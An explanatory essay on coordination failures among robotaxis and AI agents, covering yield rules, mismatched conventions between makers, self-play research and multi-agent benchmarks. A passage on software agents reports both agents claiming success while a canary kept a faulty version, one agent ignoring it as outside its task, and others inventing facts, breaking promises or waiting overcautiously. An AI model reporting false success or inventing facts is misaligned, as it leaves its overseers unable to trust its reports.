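The designer chooses the weights s and t. Suppose car A is 40 metres from a passing place and has two cars behind it, while car B is 15 metres from one and has none. If each metre counts as 1 and each following car as 20, A's score is 80 and B's is 15. B has the lower score, so it reverses. Human drivers on a narrow lane would probably make the same choice.

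Cars with radios exchange these costs directly. If a human driver or a car without a radio is involved, the others use waiting time instead. Each car waits for a time proportional to its yielding cost, plus a small random amount, and then starts to reverse. A car's sensors can detect only whether there is a car behind it, not how many, so A's cost is now 60. At 0.2 seconds per unit of cost, B would reverse after about 3 seconds and A after about 12. A would notice B moving long before its own wait ended.

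This works less well if the two costs are nearly equal. Both cars may start to reverse before either notices the other moving, and they could then drive back in and meet again. A stubborn human driver could also exploit the method by staying put until the driverless car backs up, even if the human has much more room. One of the cars also needs space to reverse into, and *A-DRIVE* assumes that the passing places never fill up.

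The paper compares A-DRIVE in simulation with a fixed rule under which cars from one direction must always back up. The simulated single-track stretch was 10 to 100 metres long, with 200 to 800 vehicles an hour from each direction. Average and worst delays were lower with A-DRIVE, although the difference was small in light traffic. In heavier traffic, the fixed rule made some cars wait a long time, and on longer stretches some had to reverse more than once.

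A rule that always favours one direction is easy to beat when traffic is heavy on both sides, so the comparison doesn't show how A-DRIVE would perform against a reservation system or a temporary traffic light. The paper's conclusion also claims improvements at intersections and merge points, but the paper reports delays only for the single-track road.

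## Robotaxis from different makers meeting on the road

A-DRIVE can clear a single-track road because all its cars compare costs in the same way. Robotaxi companies write their driving software separately, so two companies can each choose a rule that works within its own fleet but fails when the fleets meet.

### Two good rules that fail together

Suppose two driverless cars from different companies meet on a sloping street where parked cars leave room for only one, so one of them has to reverse into a gap between the parked cars. One company's rule is that the car nearer a gap reverses, and the other's is that the car going uphill reverses. (Many traffic codes give priority to the car going uphill, but the argument is the same.) Either rule works if both cars follow it.

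The rules agree if the nearest gap is behind the car going uphill. If it is behind the car going downhill, the outcome depends on which rule each car follows.

| | Downhill car follows the gap rule | Downhill car follows the slope rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Uphill car follows the gap rule** | Downhill car reverses, and both get through | Both wait |
| **Uphill car follows the slope rule** | Both reverse | Uphill car reverses, and both get through |

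If both wait, they are deadlocked. If both reverse, they may drive back in and meet again, which is a livelock.

Unlike identical robots at a doorway, these cars have rules for which one goes first, but the two rules pick different cars. Separate development can also help with the symmetry problem, because a car tuned to be assertive and one tuned to be cautious should get past each other sooner than two cautious cars.

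A company that tests its cars only with each other will see no failures, so it will not find the mismatch. If the nearest gap is equally likely to be behind either car, the two rules conflict in half of all meetings between cars from different companies. If the two fleets are large and equal in size, about half of all meetings between robotaxis involve one car from each company, so about a quarter of all meetings fail.

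Either company could fix the problem by adopting the other's rule, but if both did so at once, their rules would still conflict. As in a warehouse with robots from several suppliers, no one controls all the vehicles.

A random draw works even if only one company uses it. Suppose one car reverses with probability 1/2 in each round and otherwise waits, while the other reverses with probability q. The chance that exactly one of them reverses is ½(1 − q) + ½q = ½, whatever q is. The standoff therefore lasts two rounds on average, even against a car that always waits, though in that case the company's car would do all the reversing. The calculation assumes that the other car does not switch between waiting and reversing partway through a round, which a real car might.

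### The three-way standoff in Austin

Austin is the most likely place to see such a mismatch. 快科技 describes it as the only city where Waymo, Zoox and Tesla all run driverless taxis. Waymo has offered paid rides there since March 2025 and has about 250 cars. Zoox began deploying cars in March 2026, mainly downtown, and Tesla opened its Cybercab service to the public on 4 September. Other cities have different combinations of companies sharing the streets. In December, TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026) described new competition for Waymo and Zoox there.

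The three-way standoff of October 2026 happened on a narrow street with cars parked on both sides. According to 快科技, a Waymo and a Zoox met head-on and a Cybercab became involved. The person filming said the Waymo kept edging forward and would not give way. The Cybercab tried to reverse to make room, but repeated moves back and forth did not free the cars.

"Livelock" is a better term than 快科技's "deadlock" if the Cybercab kept moving without making progress. The account is also weaker evidence of clashing rules than it first appears, because a shared rule should produce the same behavior, with one car advancing while the other reverses. Something else must have kept the cars from passing.

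The account does not give the Cybercab's position, which would help explain what happened. If it was behind the Zoox, it may have been making room for the Zoox to reverse, and the cars stayed stuck because the Zoox did not. If it faced the Waymo, there may have been no gap within reach. The Cybercab may also have treated each pause by the Waymo as yielding, then driven forward again just as the Waymo did. Only this last explanation, or a Zoox and a Waymo each waiting for the other to reverse, would be miscoordination between different makers' cars.

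Both 快科技 and Herger rely on the bystander's video and description, and neither includes a statement from any of the three companies. Herger says people had already seen "duels" between two robotaxis, but gives no dates or places. He suggests that makers trained their cars to handle erratic human drivers, and that other robotaxis are erratic in a different way. This explanation is reasonable, but the video cannot confirm it.

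### A Cybercab between two Waymos

In early November, the wrong-lane turn described earlier left a Waymo nose to nose with a Cybercab. Chase Dowling, the Cybercab's passenger, posted a photo on 3 November and, Alvarez reports, said a second Waymo had come up behind him during the turn. Dowling's posts are the only evidence, and Alvarez's report includes no comment from Waymo or Tesla.

The wrong turn explains how the cars came to face each other, but not why they stayed there. The first Waymo could have reversed if the intersection behind it was clear, or steered into its own lane if it had room to turn. The Cybercab could have backed up only if the second Waymo backed up first. The three cars formed a closed chain if the first Waymo was waiting for the Cybercab to move, but not if it was waiting for a remote assistance agent.

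Waymo was well placed to clear this jam because it operated the cars at both ends. An agent viewing both cars could have told the rear one to back up or the front one to move into its own lane. In the October standoff, each company had only one car, and Waymo's agents can't direct a Zoox or a Cybercab. An agent who thought another company's car should reverse would have had to phone that company or wait.

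The two filmed encounters show that robotaxis from different makers can end up facing one another with no quick way out, but not how often this happens. Alvarez reports that Tesla's robotaxi service had more than 1,000 registered vehicles in Texas by late October, though not all were in Austin. Robotaxis from different companies may pass one another many times a day without trouble, but nobody films those meetings and no company publishes a count.

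### Agents that learn different conventions

Researchers can test the effects of separate development directly by training simulated agents apart and then putting them together. Many of these experiments use self-play, in which a driving policy learns by interacting with copies of itself.

Self-play is a sound way to learn a two-player game such as Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. If training reaches an equilibrium, the resulting strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. Road users, by contrast, mostly want to avoid each other, and there may be several equally good but incompatible ways to do that. Self-play settles on one, but not necessarily the one that other road users follow.

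*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) demonstrated this with a simple traffic game. Ten agents moved around a grid and could detect only nearby agents. Each earned one point for reaching its goal, then received a new goal. An agent lost five points for hitting another agent and a tenth of a point for hitting a wall. The penalty for hitting another agent had to rise gradually during training, because otherwise agents could learn never to move, as some of Müller's simulated factory vehicles did.

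In some of the 20 training runs the agents learned to keep left, and in others they learned to keep right. Both conventions worked well within a run, but an agent placed among nine agents with the other convention scored much worse.

Lerer and Peysakhovich then gave a new agent a few observations of the group it was about to join. Its training combined self-play with a second objective that rewarded it for assigning a high probability to the observed moves. Twenty moves, two from each member of the group, were enough for it to learn which side to drive on. That is far too few to learn to drive by imitation alone, but the agent learned to drive through self-play and needed the observations only to determine which of two conventions to use.

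Other tasks allow many more conventions. In a second experiment, a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, using any of 20 symbols. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and speakers and listeners from separately trained pairs could not understand each other. A few observations helped in this task too.

The method assumes that the group already has a stable convention. That is reasonable when a new robotaxi joins human traffic, but it may not hold when robotaxis from two new fleets meet, because their cars have had little time to develop one.

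### Two language models and an ambulance

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when two drivers follow different national rules. They fine-tuned (further trained) one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to follow the US rule of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle. They trained another to pull to the left, which the experiment treated as the Indian rule.

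In each simulation, an ambulance came up behind the cars on a two-lane road. GPT-4 Vision described the scene in writing, and each of the two fine-tuned models then chose an action, such as moving to the right lane or maintaining speed. A simulation counted as a failure if their choices conflicted and blocked the ambulance.

| Models | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One trained on each country's rule | 31 of 40 | 77.5% |
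| Two without the extra training | 2 of 40 | 5% |

The difference is too large to be chance, but the experiment gave the models conflicting rules on purpose. It shows how badly a mismatch can turn out but doesn't measure how likely real makers are to produce one. A company operating in Austin would program its cars to follow the rule that applies there. A comparison with two models trained on the same country's rule would also have been useful, because some failures might come from the fine-tuning itself. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that their simple experiment leaves out the complex sensors and continuous control involved in real driving.

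### Testing driving policies with strangers

Cross-play measures the same problem without building in a conflict. Researchers train several policies separately and test every pair. If J(i, j) is the score when policy i meets policy j, and there are S policies, the two averages are:

- self-play score = the sum of J(i, i) over all policies, divided by S
- cross-play score = the sum of J(i, j) over all pairs with i ≠ j, divided by S(S − 1)

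A large gap between them means that the policies rely on conventions that unfamiliar partners do not share. In the traffic game, for example, if ten of the 20 runs had settled on each side, each policy would have had nine compatible partners and ten incompatible ones.

Most cross-play tests pair policies that differ only in the random seed used in training. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes the usual setting, zero-shot coordination, in which developers agree on a learning rule, apply it independently and then let their agents meet without practising together. Robotaxi makers have agreed on much less, since each chooses its own learning method, sensors and safety margins.

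*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) proposes a harder test, with policies from separate implementations of the same algorithm. It excludes implementations that do poorly in self-play, so that a bad cross-play score does not simply reflect a badly trained agent. This is closer to separate development than changing the seed is, though the test does not involve driving.

Results for driving from 2026 are mixed. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested a self-play method called NOMAD by pairing policies trained with different random seeds and by placing a policy in recorded human traffic. NOMAD kept its advantage in both tests, so the advantage did not depend on partners from the same training run. But all the policies shared the same method and rewards.

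Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained a driving policy through self-play and tested it in 1,000 difficult situations from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, such as merges, blocked lanes and turns across oncoming cars. The policy caused almost no collisions when the other cars were driven by the same kind of policy, but its collision rate was about ten times as high when they followed a standard rule-based traffic model. Neither longer training, up to 100 billion steps, nor a more detailed reward closed the gap.

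They also tested other planners against several kinds of traffic. A planner scored zero in any situation where it caused a collision, left the road or failed to reach its goal. Otherwise, the score depended on comfort and lane keeping. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Planner | Self-play traffic | Recorded human traffic | Aggressive traffic | Cautious traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 29.1 | 20.6 | 34.0 | 16.5 |
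| Trained by self-play | 59.5 | 38.8 | 58.4 | 44.3 |
| Trained by imitating people | 33.3 | 37.7 | 34.9 | 21.5 |
| Rule-based and self-play combined | 59.4 | 41.7 | 64.0 | 47.6 |

The self-play planner overfitted to its own kind of traffic, and its score fell by a third in recorded human traffic. It still scored slightly higher there than the planner trained by imitation.

The last two columns are more relevant to standoffs. Every planner did worse in cautious traffic than in aggressive traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues explain that yielding cars block a planner that cannot negotiate, which seems to happen when two careful robotaxis meet. The simulator may exaggerate the effect, because it removes cars once they reach their goals, and aggressive cars get there sooner. In a separate test, the cautious policy collided slightly more often than the normal one, perhaps because its hesitation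 provoked conflicts.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports a similar weakness in policies intended for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The policies got through intersections without collisions in specially built scenarios, but on wider benchmarks they relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Training a policy only among cooperative copies of itself does little to prepare it for a car that won't make room.

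These tests compare research policies, not the software in a Waymo, a Zoox or a Cybercab. They also measure collisions and completed trips more than deadlocks. A direct test would run the three companies' current software together on one simulated street, and none of them has published such a test.

### The case for a shared convention

Robotaxis from different makers should be able to coordinate in most situations because they all obey the same traffic law. That law already settles the most important conventions, including which side of the road to drive on, who goes first at most intersections and where to pull over for an ambulance. The left–right split in the traffic game cannot arise between two cars that both follow Texas law.

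Makers also develop their cars in human traffic, where drivers follow conventions that the law leaves out. On a narrow street, for example, drivers often wait for a car that is already partway through. If Waymo and Zoox both learn this from people, their cars will share the convention even though the companies never discussed it. A car that meets thousands of human drivers for every rival robotaxi also has to cope with many driving styles, of which the rival's is only one.

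Very little human data may be enough for self-play to produce human-like driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) first trained a simple policy to imitate a small sample of human driving. They then trained a second policy through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from the first. The only rewards were one point for reaching the goal and minus one for a collision or for leaving the road.

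| Human driving used | Caused a collision with recorded traffic | Left the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |

With half an hour of human data, the policy caused two-thirds fewer collisions but left the road more often. Without that data, it sometimes drove aggressively through narrow gaps where the other version waited. As in Lerer and Peysakhovich's smaller-scale result, the policy learns the skill by practising with copies of itself, and a few examples steer it towards the local convention. If every maker steers its cars towards the same human convention, the cars should also become more compatible with one another.

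Self-play may not need human data if it is varied enough. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. The policy outperformed earlier systems in recorded scenarios with human drivers, although its training used no human data. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

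Distelzweig and colleagues credit this robustness to varying the rewards during training. Each simulated car received its own random weights for goals such as comfort or progress, so some cars drove aggressively and others cautiously. No single convention works well with all of them, so the policy has to respond to how the car in front of it behaves. A Waymo needs the same skill when it meets a Zoox. However, the method required ten days of large-scale training, and the Tartu policies, which used the same idea on a smaller scale, still relied too much on cooperation.

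The argument for a shared convention is strong for ordinary driving but weaker for narrow streets, where drivers often settle who goes first with waves, headlight flashes and eye contact. A robotaxi that copies only how human drivers move misses these signals. Replaying recorded traffic cannot test how it would handle such an encounter, because the recorded drivers follow their original paths and never wait to see what the robotaxi will do.

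Robotaxis from different makers could also get stuck because they have learned the same behavior from human traffic. Suppose human drivers usually back up if a robotaxi waits long enough. Waiting then works well with people, and both makers' cars could learn to do it. When two of these cars meet, neither backs up, because they have no shared rule for which one should.

Experience should reduce the problem. Each company can record its meetings with rival robotaxis and train on them. If only one company changes its software at a time, it can learn the other's convention while that convention stays the same. If both change at once, they may replace one mismatch with another, for example by each adopting the other's rule.

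### What the cars could tell one another

Cars that can exchange messages do not have to infer one another's rules. SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, divides cooperation between automated vehicles into four classes in its standard J3216. These classes would have different effects on the sloping street.

| Class | What a car sends or receives | Effect when both cars are waiting |
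|---|---|---|
| Status-sharing | Its position, its speed and what its sensors detect | Both know where the gaps are, but may still apply different rules |
| Intent-sharing | What it plans to do | Both learn that the other plans to wait, and may then both reverse |
| Agreement-seeking | A proposed plan, which the other can accept or reject | One accepts the other's plan and reverses |
| Prescriptive | An instruction that it must follow | The car that receives the instruction reverses |

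Sharing intentions is often enough if the two cars' plans differ, since each car can confirm that the other will make room. If the plans clash, the cars need an agreement or an instruction. To reach an agreement, they still need a tie-break rule, such as giving priority to the earlier request, in case both send proposals at the same moment. Waymo is unlikely to let Tesla direct its cars, so instructions would be more acceptable from a police officer or a road authority.

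There is no public evidence that any robotaxi maker's cars exchanged such messages with another maker's cars in 2026, though 快科技 cites no company for its claim that they cannot. Even without radios, the makers could publish a common rule for narrow streets. For example, the car nearer a gap could reverse, or the car going downhill could do so if the distances are about equal. Each company could then write and test its own software for the rule without seeing a competitor's code.

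## What the standoffs show about miscoordination among AI agents

Standoffs among robots and robotaxis may be small, visible cases of a wider problem, in which well-meaning AI agents get in one another's way. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Each machine is competent and does what its makers intend.
2. The joint result is worse than one the machines could have reached.
3. The cause is a lack of fit between their choices, not a fault in one of them.
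4. The same structure can arise among other AI agents, with more at stake.
5. Better individual ability does not by itself remove it.

A jam is an example of miscoordination only if the first three premises are all true of it. The last two premises determine whether the examples matter beyond warehouses and streets.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues, classifies failures among AI agents by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, the agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. In conflict, their goals differ, and they reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. In collusion, they cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

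Taken strictly, this definition of miscoordination excludes most robotaxi standoffs, because it requires the agents to have identical preferences, but each car would rather go first. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) call such situations mixed-motive in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, an early research agenda for the field. Their example is the game of Chicken, in which each of two drivers wants the other to swerve.

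The cars' interests differ only slightly, though. In the intersection game described earlier, a car that yields while the other goes loses 3 seconds, whereas each car loses 600 seconds in a ten-minute standoff. Hammond and colleagues also accept goals that are approximately identical. Their example is two autonomous vehicles on the same road, which would both lose far more from a collision than either could gain by getting ahead. Two cars from the same company have even more closely aligned goals, because the company bears both delays.

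Dafoe and colleagues separate "vertical" coordination, in which an AI system does what its owner wants, from "horizontal" coordination among agents with different owners. A robotaxi could succeed completely at vertical coordination and still get stuck because horizontal coordination fails. In 2020, they asked whether a self-driving car could tell others that it was idling in a narrow car park to let someone pull out, and whether it could communicate well enough with another brand's car to drive in close convoy.

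### Premise 1: the machines are competent

Several well-known incidents came from errors that a robotaxi could make on its own, so they don't show miscoordination among agents. In Austin, a Waymo turned into the wrong lane, and in Atlanta, a routing fault sent empty cars into cul-de-sacs. Waymo's cars had more serious faults in late 2026. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that they entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and that three more did so days after a software update meant to reduce the problem. Waymo then filed two recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The second recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

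However, machines without such faults also jam. One late warehouse robot can deadlock two others that are both following a sound plan, and Grover and colleagues' three wheeled robots stopped one another while their controllers worked as designed. The premise is therefore well supported where engineers have complete records. For robotaxis on public streets, the best candidate for such a case is the four Waymos around a van in 2024, but a bystander's video cannot show that all four were working properly.

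The phrase "what its makers intend" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the behaviour of a single car or of the whole fleet. Waymo intended each car to ask for confirmation at some dark traffic lights, but it did not intend hundreds of cars to overwhelm its staff during the San Francisco blackout. The premise is defensible for a single car, but every jam is a counterexample to it for a fleet.

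### Premise 2: a better joint result was available

Staying stopped may be the best choice for a car that cannot tell whether the other car will move, because waiting avoids a crash. A viewer who thinks the way out is obvious has the benefit of hindsight.

The fairer comparison is between rules instead of single decisions. In the intersection game, cars that considered one round at a time could wait about 100 rounds on average, and they could still collide. If p is the chance that each car goes in a round, the chance that the standoff ends in a collision is

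p²/(2p − p²) = p/(2 − p).

With p = 0.005, as in that example, this is about one in 400. A right-of-way rule that both cars followed would remove the risk and nearly all of the wait, without better sensors. Waiting can therefore be sensible for each car even when the joint arrangement is poor.

Hammond and colleagues measure miscoordination by how far agents fall short of the best joint result. This standard is almost too easy to meet, since even two cars that hesitate for two seconds miscoordinate, as human drivers do constantly. So the size of the loss matters, but for most filmed standoffs nobody has published even how long they lasted.

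### Premise 3: the cause is a lack of fit

A critic could always blame one of the machines for a standoff. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, called the failure to detect and respond to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", meaning an inadequacy in the vehicle (NHTSA, 2026). Other robotaxis are road users too, so a car that cannot get past one is arguably inadequate in the same way.

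One way to tell the two causes apart is to check whether the failure persists when the car meets a different vehicle, or none. The wrong-lane turn in Austin would have been wrong whatever car was coming the other way, and an empty Waymo can circle a cul-de-sac alone. By contrast, the rule that the car nearer a gap reverses and the rule that the uphill car reverses each work when both cars follow the same one. They fail only when the cars follow different rules, so testing either car with copies of itself will not reveal the problem.

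Two robotaxis can get stuck because their behaviors don't fit together, even if neither car is defective. Their makers are still responsible for preparing for this, and one maker can sometimes solve the problem alone, for example by having its car choose its next move at random. A regulator could reasonably require every robotaxi to have some way to break a standoff.

### Premise 4: other AI agents could fail in the same way

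Coordination failures among robots are relatively easy to notice and recover from, because robots share space that people can see, move slowly compared with software, and can usually stop safely and back out. An AI agent that edits files or manages servers may have none of these advantages.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records an example with two agents based on large language models. A faulty update had put the wrong version of a program on three online services. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one of them, called a "canary", that would later receive a small share of real traffic.

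1. Agent A listed the services to repair. The canary did not exist yet.
2. Agent B checked which version its service was running and found the faulty one.
3. Agent B built the canary with that version.
4. Agent A repaired the three services on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have had the correct version. Agent A noticed the canary in its final check but judged it outside its task.

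Neither agent waited for the other, so this was miscoordination without a deadlock. It was also harder to notice than a blocked street, because the canary would have raised no alarm until it received traffic.

| | Robots and robotaxis | Software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Usually safe, but may block others | May leave a task half done |
| Noticing a failure | Easy, because the machines stand still | Hard if every agent reports success |
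| Undoing a move | Reverse, or send someone to move the vehicle | Easy for a saved file, hard for a payment or a live system |
| Exchanging messages | Needs compatible radios and a shared protocol | Usually easy |
| Working on separate copies | Impossible for road space | Often possible for code, but not for a live system |

The last two rows mostly favour software agents, so the stakes are not the only difference between these agents and robots. Software agents can also deadlock in the classical sense. Lyu and colleagues tested a standard database method in which each agent locks whatever it reads or changes until it has finished. On ten tasks chosen because the agents would interfere, the method caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial and was only 4 per cent faster than running the agents one at a time. A database can break a deadlock by cancelling one program and discarding its changes, but an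 agent's changes to a live system have already taken effect.

The same experiments also tested a remedy, CoAgent, which notifies an agent when another changes something it relied on. The agent then repairs only the affected work. Agents with no coordination passed 13 per cent of trials. With CoAgent, the success rate came within 5 per cent of that of running agents one at a time, and the agents were 1.4 times as fast.

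*Position* (2026), which argues for adding such controls to multi-agent systems, attributes many of their failures to agents that each act correctly in isolation. There is therefore good evidence that the same structure arises among software agents. The evidence about higher stakes is weaker, because the canary was part of an experiment and harmed nobody.

Standoffs are also a poor guide to agents whose owners are rivals. Two companies' purchasing agents may fail to reach a deal because each is holding out for a better price, which is conflict rather than miscoordination. A right-of-way rule works for cars because the car that goes second loses so little, but it would not settle a dispute over a large sum.

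### Premise 5: ability alone does not remove the problem

The theoretical support for this premise is Lehmann and Rabin's proof about the dining philosophers, which applies however sophisticated their identical deterministic programs are.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on the dining philosophers problem. Five copies of a model played the philosophers, and all chose at once whether to pick up a chopstick, put down what they held, or wait. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55, Grok 4.1 in 70, Llama 4 Maverick in 77 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90. Philosophers that chose at random deadlocked in only 13 per cent, because random choices break the symmetry between them. With 20 to 30 runs each, however, the difference from GPT-5.2 could be chance.

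Changing the rules of interaction had a much larger effect than changing the model. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Condition | Runs that deadlocked |
|---|---|
| Five philosophers, no messages | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% |
| Instruction to sometimes wait a turn or two before picking up | 0% |
| Instruction that alternate seats start with opposite hands | 0% |
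| Ten philosophers, no messages | 10% |

One round of messages barely helped, probably because the philosophers announced their plans simultaneously and had no chance to adjust them. The test defines deadlock strictly. A run counts as deadlocked if at any moment every chopstick is taken and nobody can eat, even though the philosophers could still put their chopsticks down, or if it ends before everyone has eaten enough. Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 60 per cent of runs even when the philosophers took turns, because it waited too often, as an overcautious robotaxi does.

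More capable models do coordinate better, however. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 32 tasks that a single agent could easily solve with all the information. They then split the information between two copies of the same model and let them talk. The weakest models succeeded about half as often in pairs as they had alone. The loss shrank steadily as models became more capable, but even the best did somewhat worse in pairs. Pairs typically failed because they invented facts, did not ask each other for missing ones, or accepted an answer without checking it. Instructions that targeted these habits recovered a substantial part of the loss.

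AI agents also coordinate poorly when programming. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asked pairs of agents to add one feature each to the same software. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only 25 per cent of tasks, about half the rate of one agent that built both features. They sent vague or late messages, broke promises and misjudged what their partner was doing. In *Relic* (2026), a better-organised pair did about as well as a single agent. Of 47 CooperBench tasks, one Claude Opus 4.6 agent solved 26, an ordinary pair 13, and a pair using the Relic system 28.

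The problem persists in newer models. In *Sanzaru* (October 2026), a test based on defusing a bomb, teams of three GPT-5.6-Luna agents did far worse than one such agent with all the information. Some agents had a correct instruction for two or more turns but asked again instead of acting on it. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that among models with public weights, larger ones did not consistently perform better.

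Central planners such as LaCAM now route hundreds of robots through layouts where simpler methods deadlock. They are weaker counterevidence than they seem, because the planner decides for the robots rather than making each one better at coordinating. Müller's learned policies are a closer counterexample because each robot decides for itself, but they did much worse in conditions unlike their training.

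The premise therefore holds if "individual ability" means skill at one's own task. It is much weaker if the term includes predicting and communicating with others, since coordination requires those skills. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as such skills improve, except where agents must decide in a split second or communication takes too many resources. They also warn that greater ability could make conflict and collusion worse. Robotaxis from different makers remain at risk of deadlock, however well each one drives, as long as they cannot exchange messages.

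### How often standoffs happen

Videos are weak evidence of how often standoffs happen, because people film what looks odd. Two human drivers stuck in a narrow street rarely attract millions of views. Waymo completed about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). At that volume, a one-in-a-million event would happen about every 20 days. A fair comparison also needs a rate for human drivers, since they cause gridlock too.

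Official data are incomplete. When Waymo disclosed its stoppages during the blackout, it reserved the right to keep such data confidential in its quarterly reports. Some totals are still public. Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California from July to September 2026, or about once every 206 miles. This total is not a count of standoffs, since a car may need help whether or not another robotaxi is nearby.

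Public figures give only a very wide range for how often Waymos get into standoffs with each other. The lower rate comes from two filmed standoffs in San Francisco that might have involved miscoordination, the one around the van in 2024 and the one in a dead end in 2025. Waymo reports 82.4 million driverless miles in the Bay Area up to June 2026, or one such video per 41 million miles. If every stop with remote help were a standoff, there would be one every 206 miles. This upper rate is 200,000 times the lower one, and it still leaves out standoffs that end without help.

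A modest audit could narrow this range. If reviewers examined 3,000 of those stops at random and found no standoff between robotaxis, they could be 95 per cent confident that such standoffs made up less than 0.1 per cent of the total, or at most about 160 a quarter, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. To judge how well the cars coordinate, the reviewers would also need to know how many times two robotaxis needed the same space and got through. Waymo could estimate this for its own fleet from its cars' logs, but including encounters with a Zoox or a Cybercab would require records from both companies.

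### Blocked ambulances and prevented crashes

A stopped robotaxi does the most harm when it delays an ambulance or a fire engine. In its July letter, NHTSA described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency services. Some had blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others had driven into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. The agency pointed out that human drivers who obstruct responders face fines and even jail.

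The letter named no companies or incidents. Carrier Management (2026) cites local reports that in late May a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked fire engines on their way to a burning apartment building. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that emergency service leaders had also told regulators that driverless fleets, Waymo's in particular, were "backsliding".

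Most obstruction by robotaxis comes from faults in individual cars, not miscoordination among AI agents. For example, a car that fails to recognise a fire scene obstructs people rather than other AI agents. Obstruction matters when assessing robotaxis, but it adds little to the five-premise argument unless robotaxis block one another and an ambulance gets stuck behind them.

The standoffs need to be weighed against Waymo's crash figures. Waymo estimates that its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 55 fewer, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. It also reports 82 per cent (357) fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed. Quartz (2026) notes that the research was peer-reviewed, but that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

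These figures cover about 271 million miles, so Waymo prevented roughly one serious crash every 5 million miles. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles in California from July to September 2026, which would mean about seven prevented crashes at that rate. Delays to emergency services would have to cause about seven comparable injuries or deaths in a quarter to cancel the benefit. That seems unlikely, but nobody has published a count, and crash statistics don't include patients whose ambulances arrive late. The benefit doesn't justify the obstruction, because a car can avoid crashes without blocking a fire engine.

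### Would fewer standoffs mean more collisions?

A company that reduced standoffs only by making its cars more willing to move would probably increase the risk of collisions. The November recalls involved the opposite error to freezing, with some Waymos moving when a police officer's hand signals required them to stay stopped. Even backing out to let another car pass carries some risk, and the two Waymos in the dead-end street touched during a multi-point turn.

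Other remedies avoid this trade-off. A right-of-way rule or a shared tie-break settles which car should move, which reduces the chance that both wait and the chance that both go. A company could also send fewer empty cars into narrow streets. Hubbard calculates that 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in California that quarter carried no rider, so some meetings between its cars were probably avoidable.

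The California data show no sign of a trade-off so far, although they are only a rough test. Waymo's reported collisions fell from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third, while its mileage rose by 18 per cent, so collisions per mile fell by about 40 per cent. The rate of stops with remote help stayed the same. Extra caution may not even prevent collisions. In Distelzweig and colleagues' simulations, the cautious driving policy collided slightly more often than the normal one.
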